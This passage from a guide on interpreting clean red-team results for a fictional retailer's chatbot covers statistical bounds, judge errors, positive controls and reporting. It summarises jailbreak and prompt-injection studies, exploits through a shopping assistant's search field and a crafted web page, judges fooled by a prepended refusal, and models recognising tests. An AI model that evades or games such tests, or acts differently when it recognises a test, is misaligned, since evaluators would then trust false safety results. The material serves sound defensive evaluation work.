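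The 0.33 percent bound also applies only to the whole mixture of attacks. The bound is 1.1 percent for the plan's 270 attempts at improper refunds alone, and 3.3 percent for its 90 attempts to run up the computing bill. A retailer that quotes only the overall figure is counting failed attacks on its computing budget as evidence that its refund service is secure.

### How often a faulty chatbot passes

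The same formula gives the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a chatbot with a known fault rate would pass the test.

| True success rate | Chance that all 900 attempts fail | Attempts needed to reduce that chance to 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 299 |
| 0.5 percent | 1.1 percent | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 41 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 91 percent | 29,956 |

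If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, the retailer still has a 41 percent chance of seeing every attempt fail. To reduce the chance of wrongly certifying the chatbot to 5 percent, the retailer would need more than three times as many attempts. Each further tenfold drop in the fault rate multiplies the number of attempts needed by ten.

### How far the result should change a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one possibility over another. Here it is the probability of a clean result if the higher success rate is true, divided by the probability of a clean result if the lower rate is true. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero strongly favours the lower rate.

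For rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.99^900 divided by 0.999^900, or about 0.0003, so the 900 failures are very strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the ratio is about 0.64, so the same failures are weak evidence for the lower rate.

Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. Suppose the finance director thinks the success rate is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. Multiplying 9 by 0.00029 gives odds of 0.0026 to 1, so his belief in the higher rate should fall from 90 percent to about 0.3 percent. If he is deciding between 0.1 and 0.05 percent from the same starting odds, the same test result should lower his belief in the higher rate only from 90 percent to 85 percent.

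Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the starting odds matter more than usual when nothing has gone wrong. Their main example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a contrast agent, a substance that makes parts of the body show up on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the new agent's risk is 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's risk. If doctors begin by assuming that the two are probably about equally risky, the limit falls to 0.11 percent.

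Choosing a supposedly neutral starting position does not avoid the problem, because there are several to choose from. For the retailer's 900 failed attacks, one common choice gives a limit of about 0.33 percent and another gives about 0.21 percent. The retailer also lacks a long record like the old contrast agent's. Its best evidence is the first exercise, in which a simple fraud worked 11 times out of 30, so it has little reason to start with optimistic odds.

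Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as though it were an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8 percent with the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, but 5.3 percent with the best estimate of that rate. The bound looked cautious, but it made the danger seem a third as large. A retailer could make the same mistake with a fraud alarm that has never gone off falsely in 900 honest conversations. If it assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that record, it will dismiss too many real alarms.

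### Thirty ideas or 900 attempts?

Thirty variants of one attack can all fail for the same reason. If the refund service now rejects any second claim for the same kettle, the retailer learns this from the first variant and very little from the other 29.

In the extreme case, each idea works in all its variants or in none. The retailer then has 30 independent results instead of 900, and the upper bound on the share of ideas of this kind that could still work is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 percent.

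Most cases lie between the two extremes. Vets face a similar difficulty, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains, because animals on the same farm tend to be alike, so testing many animals on a few farms gives less information than the total suggests. The usual correction, which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* gives for medical trials that enrol people in groups, uses a number called the design effect:

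> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants per idea, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of variants of the same idea. The correlation is 0 if those results are no more alike than the results of any other attempts, and 1 if the variants always succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9. Dividing 900 by 3.9 gives an effective sample of about 231 attempts.

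| Correlation within an idea | Effective number of attempts | Upper bound from the effective number | Upper bound from a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0.33 percent | 0.33 percent |
| 0.1 | 231 | 1.3 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 0.34 | 83 | 3.6 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 0.48 | 60 | 4.8 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5 percent | 9.5 percent |

The last column uses a fuller method that lets the success rate vary from one idea to the next. Its bounds are lower than those from the design effect in the middle rows, because the design effect corrects for the spread of an average, while the bound after a run of failures depends on the chance of seeing no successes at all. Even so, a correlation of 0.1 at least doubles the bound.

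The retailer would have calculated the value 0.34 from its first exercise if the double refund had been the only success. This figure is rough because it rests on a single idea. The value 0.48 comes from a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office tasks in simulated workspaces. The pilot measured how alike repeated trials of the same task were. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, the correlation was 0.258. Each of its 120 prompts received 20 answers, and the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Both studies repeated the same task or prompt, so the correlation between reworded attacks may be lower.

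The retailer cannot measure the correlation from its clean result because there is no variation when every attempt fails. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), which concerns attacks that plant false entries in an AI agent's memory, reports a count of zero in 141 trials, which presents the same problem. Treating the trials as independent gave an upper bound of 2.65 percent. Assuming correlations of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 raised it to 8.8, 16.6, 27.1 and 41.7 percent. The figures in an earlier draft were too low because they were calculated as if all the groups of trials were the same size. The retailer's groups are the same size, so it avoids that error, but it still has to assume a correlation and report it.

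For the same number of attempts, adding ideas helps more than adding variants. If the retailer used 90 ideas with 10 variants each and the correlation was 0.1, the effective number would rise from 231 to 474, and the bound calculated from it would fall from 1.3 to 0.6 percent. However, somebody would have to think of 60 more ideas.

### What a clean result can certify

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses the question most directly. It is a preprint, published without peer review, from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary and goes back to the rule of three. Kaur's contribution is to show that a tester can calculate, before starting, what a test with no successful attacks would establish.

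Kaur compares an elevated success rate with an acceptable one, usually half as high. The tester chooses a target likelihood ratio, such as 0.5 to halve the odds of the elevated rate. The lowest elevated rate for which a clean result can reach that target is approximately:

> boundary = −ln(target ratio) ÷ (n × (1 − r))

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, n is the number of independent attempts and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one. With 900 attempts and r at one half, the retailer can halve the odds of any elevated rate above about 0.15 percent, but can cut them to a tenth only for rates above about 0.5 percent. If clustering makes the 900 attempts equivalent to only 231 independent ones, the threshold for halving the odds rises to 0.6 percent. Even 100,000 independent attempts, which Kaur uses as an example of the largest feasible test, cannot halve the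 odds of a rate below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer failures, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The target ratio depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the starting odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or lower to justify release. Reaching that ratio takes 915 independent failed attacks if the elevated rate is 1 percent, so the retailer would fall just short. It takes 9,204 if the rate is 0.1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

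Kaur then applies this reasoning to eight published sets of test prompts. The table lists five of them, with the chance that a model would pass despite giving harmful replies at the stated rate. Figures that the paper does not print were calculated with Kaur's formula.

| Test suite | Prompts | Chance of passing at a 1 percent rate | Chance of passing at a 0.1 percent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1 percent | 77.9 percent |
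| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3 percent | 73.1 percent |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8 percent | 67.0 percent |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5 percent | 59.4 percent |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | less than 0.1 percent | 12.2 percent |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep false certification below 5 percent when the failure rate is 1 percent, but none is large enough when it is 0.1 percent. Kaur uses this to answer critics who consider such benchmarks almost worthless, arguing that they are useful for common failures, though far too small for rare ones.

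Kaur audited only the suites' size, taking the number of prompts from each and assuming the failure rates. XSTest's 250 prompts measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a clean result on either would not show that a model resists attack. Kaur discloses both problems and defends the comparison by arguing that people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

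Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes far more attempts than setting an upper bound on the rate for one. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A test using AdvBench would detect that fall only 22.6 percent of the time. A retailer that changes its system prompt probably can't show a modest improvement with another 900 attempts.

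Published reports often leave out the numbers needed for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures by AI companies and found only one result with an exact count of both failures and tests. That result, in the report on Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2, was that 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply worse than a standard refusal. But the company sampled five replies to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so the rate per reply, which is what a user would experience, is unknown.

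*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) instead counts attempts, so one harmful request disguised in several ways is counted several times. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a prompt counts as a success when any one of several tries works, a tester can raise the success rate simply by trying more often. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

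### One success against 900 failures

Kaur also calculates when a single success is stronger evidence than a run with no successes. The likelihood ratios below are for 900 independent attempts. A ratio above 1 means the result is more likely under the higher rate.

| Rates under comparison | All 900 attempts fail | One of the 900 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent or 0.5 percent | 0.011 | 0.022 |
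| 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 percent or 0.005 percent | 0.96 | 1.91 |

In the bottom row, the clean result provides almost no evidence, while one success nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. In the middle row, the clean result is slightly stronger evidence than one success. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.077 percent, or 1 in 1,300. This threshold falls as the number of attempts grows, and is 0.133 percent for AdvBench's 520 prompts.

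In the top row, the retailer would expect nine successes at a rate of 1 percent, so finding only one suggests that the rate is lower. Kaur's abstract describes a clean result as "outweighing a single reproduced failure" when failures are common enough. The arithmetic is correct, but with 900 attempts, both results favour the lower rate whenever the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 0.15 percent. The clean result just favours it more strongly.

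The retailer should still fix whatever caused the one success, because a thief who has a working method can use it however rarely other people's methods work. Kaur treats whether the system can produce the harm at all as a separate question. A reproduced success nearly settles that question, but when the harm is rare, a test with no successful attacks provides almost no evidence about it.

Reproducing the success is important because the judge may be wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that programs which only look for telltale phrases flag about 90 percent of real successes and 30 percent of harmless replies. A flag from such a program has a likelihood ratio of only 3.

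### Attacks that do not discriminate

So far the attacks have been fixed in advance, but a skilled tester adapts. Kaur extends the argument to adaptive testing by considering how often the whole procedure succeeds against an unsafe system and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one.

Suppose an expert who spends a week attacking a chatbot succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If she fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11. Her failed week then gives about as much evidence as 4,400 failed prompts from a fixed list would give for distinguishing a success rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent.

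Now suppose that her method succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds. The ratio for a failed attack is then 0.1 divided by 0.1, which is 1, so her failure proves nothing. The retailer cannot tell from an advertised success rate of 90 percent which of these two testers it has hired. Weak attacks are just as uninformative. If the chatbot refuses 500 requests for obscenities, the ratio for a fault in the refund service is also 1.

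Kaur's percentages are illustrative rather than measured. To measure the first rate, a tester needs a weakness known to be present (a positive control), and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report how often their procedures detect such weaknesses. The second rate is even harder to measure, because someone has to know that a system is acceptable before counting the successful attacks against it.

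Adaptive tests are also easy to miscount. If the expert sends 100 messages and bases each on the reply to the last, she has run one trial. A second trial has to start over with another tester, or at least without anything learned from the first. The retailer counts each conversation as one attempt, which is reasonable only if its testers don't use what they learned in earlier conversations, and good testers usually do.

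In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on four models in July. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A further 500 jailbreaks chosen by an expert also included universal ones against Grok and Gemini, but none against Claude or GPT.

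The two clean results are some evidence of security because the same jailbreaks broke other models. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3 percent of the random jailbreaks would work against either of the two. However, the team drew its 1,000 from more than 100 million possible combinations, so more than 300,000 could still work. The jailbreaks also share 67 building blocks, so they are not fully independent. Timm and colleagues discount near-duplicates when they estimate the cost of breaking a model, but the discount depends on which jailbreaks succeeded, so it cannot be applied when none do. They warn that meeting their standard does not guarantee security.

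### Do Kaur's assumptions suit a business chatbot?

The conclusion depends little on setting the acceptable rate at half the elevated one. If the retailer will accept only a rate of zero, the elevated rate at which 900 failed attempts halve the odds falls from 0.15 to 0.08 percent. The conclusion would change much more if the two rates were nearly equal, but then it would matter little to the retailer which was true.

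The ceiling of 100,000 attempts is less convincing as a limit set by budget. If the retailer paid 2 pence per conversation, an invented price, 300,000 attempts would cost 6,000 pounds in model fees. If they were independent and all failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.001 percent. But attempts are not independent when a program writes 10,000 variants of each of 30 ideas. With a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same idea, the bound rises to 1 percent using the design effect, or 0.16 percent using the beta-binomial model. The main limit is the supply of new ideas, as Kaur implies by specifying independent trials. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare failures more efficiently than the formula allows.

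The biggest difference is that Kaur writes mainly about language models, and nobody can rule out a harmful reply by reading a model's code. But a programmer can read the line of code that enforces the refund service's 50-pound cap. That line and one direct test of the service are better evidence about the cap than 900 conversations in which the chatbot did not request a larger refund.

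## Why might an attack fail although the chatbot is unsafe?

A tester asks the fictional retailer's chatbot for the address on a stranger's order, and the chatbot declines. In the calculation based on the 900 failed attempts, this refusal counts as further evidence that the chatbot is secure. That may be right, but the refusal shows only what happened in one conversation, and it could have other explanations.

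| Possible explanation | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The defence held | Switch the defence off on the copy and see whether the attack now works |
| The tester lacked skill or time | See whether the same tester can find a weakness that is certainly there |
| The attack went to the wrong entry point | Send one harmless forbidden request through every entry point |
| The judge missed a success | Have a person reread the failures, and mix in some known successes |
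| A block or rate limit stopped the tester | Count the attempts that got a real reply, and repeat them from many accounts |
| The test copy differed from the live chatbot | Compare the two configurations and repeat some attacks on the live chatbot |
| The model recognised a test | Repeat the attacks without any sign of a test |
| The chatbot has changed since the test | Compare today's model, instructions and tools with those in the report |
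| The harm was impossible | Try the forbidden action directly, using the chatbot's own permissions |

An attack may fail because a defence held or because the harm was impossible, and either is good news. Under the other explanations, the chatbot may be unsafe. Several explanations can be true at once. For example, if an attack was both weak and aimed at the wrong entry point, hiring a better tester to attack the same entry point may not change the result.

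### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* treats an attack success rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates survival among future patients. What the rate estimates depends on four things. The goals are the harms testers try to cause. The conditions include the testers' access, information and resources, and the system's settings. The judge decides which attempts succeeded, and the aggregation is the rule for combining many attempts into one figure.

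One of the paper's examples is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The new method succeeded 89 percent of the time and the established one 31 percent. But the new method produced 392 replies to each harmful request, from which a program picked the most promising one for the judge, while the established method produced only one. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of 392 will be (1 − 0.99^392). The gap in success rates therefore doesn't show which method is better.

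Aggregation matters even when every attack fails, because the upper bound depends on whether the retailer counts 900 attempts or 30 ideas.

Poorly chosen attack goals can also make test results misleading. The paper examines ten prompts that an earlier study used as forbidden political requests. Only one clearly broke the model supplier's policy, seven were borderline, and two broke no rule. Counting answers to prompts that don't clearly break the policy as successful attacks makes a system look worse than it is.

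### Weak attacks and wrong entry points

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) describes a set of programs that attack customer-service agents by playing a customer who knows the company's policy. One program plans the deception and helps keep the messages free of anything that would reveal the request as improper. In one example, the customer wants to cancel a flight booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation, so he makes a false statement about the flight and hopes the agent won't check it.

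A tester who asks the retailer's chatbot to "ignore the refund policy" reveals in his first message that he is trying to get around it. His failure is weak evidence that the chatbot would refuse a customer who has read the policy and knows which lie would get a refund. The retailer could give the same task to someone who works at the returns desk and see whether they do better.

An attack can also fail because a skilled tester chose the wrong entry point. In March 2026, researchers at the security company Rein Security examined a major retailer's AI shopping assistant, according to the company's account in SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*. Rein Security doesn't name the retailer, for legal reasons. The assistant appeared to have a filter that kept conversations to shopping, but the filter was stricter in the chat window than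 in the app's ordinary search field.

The researchers got in mainly through the search field. They say they also exploited the assistant's ability to read outside websites and eventually ran their own code on the system behind it. A tester who used only the chat window might have recorded nothing but refusals.

This account comes entirely from the vendor, Rein Security, which began the project to demonstrate that filters around a model are not enough. Outsiders can't check its claims without knowing the retailer's name. Rein says it reported the flaws on 13 March and that the retailer still had not fixed them on 16 July, 125 days later. The claim about running code is the most serious and needs the most support. The claim that the filter was uneven is easier to believe, because a company can add a filter to its new chat window and forget that an older search field feeds the same model.

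The chip maker NVIDIA lists questions that an attacker asks when first mapping a system, including which routes carry his data to the model and where the guardrails are. The retailer can answer these itself, then send a harmless request that the chatbot is meant to refuse, such as one for a limerick, through every route. If the request is refused in the chat box but works from a delivery note, the filter covers the chat box but not the delivery note. This test takes a few minutes, and the retailer should do it before deciding where to send 900 attempts.

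### Successes that the judge missed

If a judge misses 30 percent of successes, it counts only 0.7 of them. The clean result limits the counted rate to 0.33 percent, so the limit on the true rate p is higher:

> counted rate = 0.7 × p
>
> upper bound on p = 0.332 percent ÷ 0.7 = 0.47 percent

This assumes that the judge misses successful attacks at random. If it misses every successful attack in Polish, the clean result is no evidence about attacks in Polish, no matter how many the testers made.

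The assumed 30 percent miss rate is not especially pessimistic. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies to harmful requests. The last column of the table applies the retailer's arithmetic to Gao's results.

| Judge | Real successes caught | Upper bound after 900 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained for grading | 97.4 percent | 0.34 percent |
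| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8 percent | 0.51 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9 percent | 5.6 percent |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune the grading instructions, so a retailer using a current large model should do better. Small models are still popular as judges because they are cheap to run, but they are easy to fool. When Gao added only a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful reply, the three models reversed 39 to 88 percent of their correct verdicts. In a separate check of 80 altered replies, the refusal sentence misled a human grader twice. The retailer's chatbot could produce such a reply by itself if it apologised that it can't discuss other customers' orders and then gave the street name.

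A model that judges whether attacks succeeded can miss every success and still agree with a better judge on most replies. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The small model Llama-3.1-8B classed none as compliant, while Claude Opus 5 classed 179 as compliant. Yet the small model agreed with the study's reference judge on 78 percent of the replies. The reference judge classed 71.6 percent of the replies as refusals, so a judge that labelled everything a refusal would have scored nearly as well.

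The reference judge classified 128 replies as compliant, but the small model labelled 96 of them evasions and the other 32 refusals. Many of the attacks asked for harmful instructions in the form of a story or a historical account. The grading rules gave fiction and educational overviews as examples of evasion, and the small model seems to have graded the replies by their style and ignored their content.

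Bin Safi recommends reporting the number of replies in each category, which takes no extra work. A count of 180 evasions and no successes gives testers a good reason to read those 180 replies. Bin Safi found this failure only in small models giving one-word verdicts, and the study had no established correct answers to compare the verdicts with. When the three worst judges were excluded, the highest count of compliant replies from any judge was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of replies.

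Judges also make the opposite mistake, raising false alarms that make attacks look more successful than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels and reports that under attack conditions they do only slightly better than chance. It emphasises false alarms partly because people labelled only the replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful, so nobody saw the successes that judge missed. Companies can miss successes in the same way when their staff review only flagged attempts. If a test flags none, the only attempts left for people to check are those judged to have failed.

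A spot check of the failures may not reveal successful attacks that the judge missed. Suppose someone at the retailer rereads a random 100 of the 900 failures and finds no missed successes. If the judge had missed 25, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5 percent of the time. Rereading all 900 at one minute each takes 15 hours, which is reasonable for a chatbot that pays refunds.

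The retailer's main judge is a program that searches for an invented customer's street name, so its result doesn't depend on a judgment about what is harmful. But a search for "Larkspur Road" can miss "Larkspur Rd" or the same name in Greek letters. According to *GreyZone* (2026), an automated red-teaming service may also see only part of what an AI agent did. If a hired firm's tool reads only the chat window, it will record a failed attack when the chatbot refuses in the chat but emails a transcript containing the address.

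### Blocks, copies and updates

Suppose the chatbot blocks a customer account after 40 suspicious conversations, and the testers' program uses a single account for its 270 attempts to open strangers' orders. The last 230 attempts get an error message, and the program records them as failures. The retailer thinks the upper bound on the success rate of these attacks is 1.1 percent, but it is 7.2 percent because only the first 40 attempts tested the chatbot.

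The block protects against someone with one account, but the refund fraudster in the retailer's threat model has a dozen, which would give him 480 attempts. Testers should report the block as a separate result and repeat the attacks from several accounts. Suppliers' blocks can interrupt a test too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful material for grading often led to account suspensions, which could have biased the results.

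A precaution on the test copy can have the same effect. Somebody might turn off outgoing email so that no customer receives a strange message. Then, of the 150 attempts to email a stranger's words to a customer, the 140 made on the copy could not have succeeded. Only the 10 live attempts count as evidence, and the upper bound on the success rate of this kind of attack rises from 2.0 to 26 percent.

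Researchers often limit tools this way for good reasons. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026), the agents could read market data but make only simulated trades. Such a test can show whether an agent requests a bad trade, but not whether a real trading system would accept it. The retailer can compare the copy's settings with the live ones and confirm that an honest customer's transcript arrives. If it can't account for the differences, it should rely only on its 60 live attempts. Even if those were independent, they give an upper bound no lower than 4.9 percent.

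The system may also change during the exercise. If the model supplier installs an update after 450 attempts, the retailer has tested two chatbots 450 times each, and the bound for the current one is 0.66 percent. Recording the model version with every attempt would reveal the update, provided the supplier changes the version name when it changes the model.

### Does the model recognise the test?

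A language model might follow its rules more strictly when a conversation looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. In all six, a simple statistical classifier given only the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites reports of evaluation awareness in proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

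An internal difference between the two kinds of prompt doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models can frame a test in several ways, with different effects on behaviour, so a single figure for awareness can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

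These studies are about language models in general, but *Trilemma* (2026) is closer to a business setting. It places AI agents in a simulated workplace and uses other models to label whether an agent's reasoning treats the situation as a test, for instance by calling the company fictional or mentioning a grader. There seems to be no published evidence that a deployed business chatbot has passed a red-team exercise because its model recognised the test. This possibility is worth checking, but it shouldn't be the first explanation for a refusal.

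The retailer can easily remove the obvious clues that a conversation is a test. An order from "Test Customer 14" of 1 Example Street looks like a test, so the invented customers should have ordinary names and complaints. To learn whether the clues matter, testers can run the same attacks with and without them. If every attack fails both times, they can't tell whether the clues made a difference, so the comparison is more informative with a version of the chatbot against which some of the attacks succeed.

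### When the harm is impossible

Suppose the tester asks the chatbot to change the delivery address on an order, and the attempt fails because the chatbot has no tool for changing addresses. This is much stronger evidence than a refusal, because another wording might overcome a refusal, but neither rewording the request nor replacing the model would give the chatbot the missing tool.

The chatbot's statement that it can't change addresses isn't proof, because a language model can be wrong about its tools. A programmer should look up what the chatbot's account in the order database is allowed to do, then use that account to try to change an address directly. If the database rejects the change, the chatbot can't make it through that account, but the programmer still has to look for other routes.

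An attack can fail because the tester missed a way in through the software around the chatbot. Meta's Muse, an assistant that carries out tasks in its users' online accounts, has a system meant to keep login credentials away from the AI agent. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that researchers at NebuSec reached credentials anyway. They began with a specially made web page, which the assistant opened to export as a document. Flaws in the surrounding software then let them take over the virtual machine that ran the assistant. Meta fixed the flaws before the researchers published, and there was no evidence that criminals had used them. The researchers did not show that they could reach other users' machines.

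Attempts to cause a harm that the chatbot can't cause should not count towards the bound for harms it can cause. If a testing firm tries 200 times to make the chatbot change addresses, which it can't do, the retailer learns nothing about refunds.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a weakness that testers know is present and use to check that their test can find it. Without one, when a test finds nothing, they may not be able to tell whether the test was good or useless.

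The most direct way to estimate what share of faults testers find is to plant some. Before the exercise, a programmer who isn't one of the testers adds ten faults to a separate copy of the chatbot. These might include an order form that accepts any postcode, or a help page containing text that the model follows as instructions. The testers don't know how many faults there are or where they are. If they find seven, the retailer can assume that they would find roughly 70 percent of similar faults.

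The finance director can use that figure to work out how far a clean result should change his mind. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the real chatbot contains one such fault. If the testers would find it 70 percent of the time, a clean result should lower his estimate to 23 percent (0.3 ÷ 1.3). If they had found only two of the ten planted faults, his estimate should fall only to 44 percent.

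Ten planted faults are a small sample, so even testers who find all ten could be missing up to 26 percent of similar faults, by the same calculation as for the failed attacks. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because the programmer can plant only faults he can imagine, and the testers may well imagine the same ones.

An older version of the chatbot avoids that problem because its faults are real. The retailer can keep the version that paid the double refund and give it to testers who haven't read the first report. In the first exercise, 11 of 30 variants of that fraud worked, so a capable team with enough time should find it. The model supplier may withdraw the old model, and the retailer would then lose this control.

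Testers can repeat the same attacks on a copy of the chatbot with the guardrails off. If attacks that failed before now succeed, the guardrails were stopping them. If they still fail, either the model refused them on its own or the attacks were too weak. Trying them on an older or weaker model can help distinguish those two cases.

Judges also need controls, which are replies already known to be harmful. Gao tested two human graders this way, and they recognised 12 of 12 and 11 of 12. A perfect score on 12 is still compatible with missing up to 22 percent of harmful replies. With 40 controls and no misses, that limit falls to 7.2 percent. The controls should include difficult cases, such as a reply that refuses and then complies, because obvious cases alone can overstate a judge's accuracy.

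### What a report of a clean result must state

Testers can prove that an attack succeeded by showing the exchange. In the reports that *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes, each finding includes the exact exchange that established it, and the report gives the total number of dialogues. A report with no findings has no such exchange, so readers have to judge it by what the testers tried and how they would have noticed a success.

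Existing proposals cover part of what a test report should include. Bin Safi asks for eight disclosures, including the exact judge, its full instructions and the number of replies in each category. Gao asks for the judge's error rates on replies that people have labelled, and at least one attempt to fool it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends defining what is being measured beforehand, and reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method if it differs between them. A business chatbot also has tools, entry points and a test copy, so its report should cover those too. The entries below are invented.

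| What the report must state | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| System and dates | Website chatbot, 7 to 24 April, with the model version and system prompt attached; nobody tested the phone app |
| Threat model | A bored customer, a refund fraudster, a reseller of computing and a customer's former partner |
| Testers and access | 300 attempts by internal testers and 600 by external testers, all with the system prompt and list of tools |
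| Entry points | Chat box, delivery note, order form and help pages, with the number of attempts at each |
| Attempts | 30 ideas with 30 variants each; 840 attempts on the copy and 60 live; all received a reply |
| Differences between copy and live chatbot | The fraud alarms were off on the copy |
| Signs of a test | Ordinary names and addresses; no comparison with obvious test accounts |
| Judge | Payment log and street-name search, which caught 38 of 40 known successes; a person reread all 900 attempts |
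| Positive controls | Testers found 8 of 10 planted faults and missed both of those in the delivery note |
| Result | No successes; upper bounds of 1.1 percent for refunds, 1.1 for orders, 2.0 for emails, 2.5 for wrong answers and 3.3 for computing, if attempts are independent and the judge misses nothing |
| Effect of similar variants | The overall bound is 0.33 percent if attempts are independent, and 1.3 percent with a correlation of 0.1 |
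| Harms that are impossible | The chatbot can't change a delivery address; the database rejected a direct request on 9 April |
| When the result expires | At the next change of model, instructions, documents or tools |

The retailer should keep the record of all 900 conversations so that somebody with a better judge can grade them again. It should also repeat the delivery-note attacks before relying on the result, because its testers missed both of the faults that were certainly present there.

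## How much do skill and persistence change the result?

An attacker might find a fault that the fictional retailer's testers missed, either because he knows something they didn't or because he is still trying a month after they have finished.

### A ladder of attackers

The table ranks five kinds of attacker by capability. The figures are invented, based on the assumption that the chatbot blocks an account after 40 suspicious conversations, each of which counts as one attempt.

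| Attacker | Skill | Time | Money | Accounts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bored customer | None | Ten minutes | None | 1 | 3 |
| Copier of published prompts | Can search and paste | An evening | None | 1 | 30 |
| Fraudster | Knows the refund policy and which stories staff believe | A month | 200 pounds | 12 | 480 |
| Specialist | Knows how language models fail and learns from each reply | Several weeks | 2,000 pounds | 5 | 200 |
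| Organised group with automated tools | Employs specialists and programmers | Several months | 50,000 pounds | 500 | 20,000 |

A typical two-week test falls between the fraudster's attack and the specialist's. Two testers have at most 160 working hours between them, and the tests in Singapore's pilot usually took 50 to 100 hours. If the retailer chose well, its testers have a specialist's knowledge. They also start with the system prompt and the list of tools, which an attacker would have to discover. But they divide their attempts among 30 ideas, while a specialist can spend a month on the most promising one.

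If these testers fail, a bored customer will probably fail too, because he has less skill and persistence. Most fraudsters will probably fail as well, though one who used to work at the returns desk may know a story that the testers didn't think of. The failed test is weak evidence that the specialist would fail, and even weaker evidence that the organised group would, because the group can make more than 20 times as many attempts as the retailer's testers did.

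### The arithmetic of repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to three success rates. The retailer's clean result cannot exclude any of them, since its upper bound is 0.33 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | 30 attempts | 480 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 20,000 attempts |
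|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 percent | 9 percent | 80 percent | 96 percent | over 99.9 percent |
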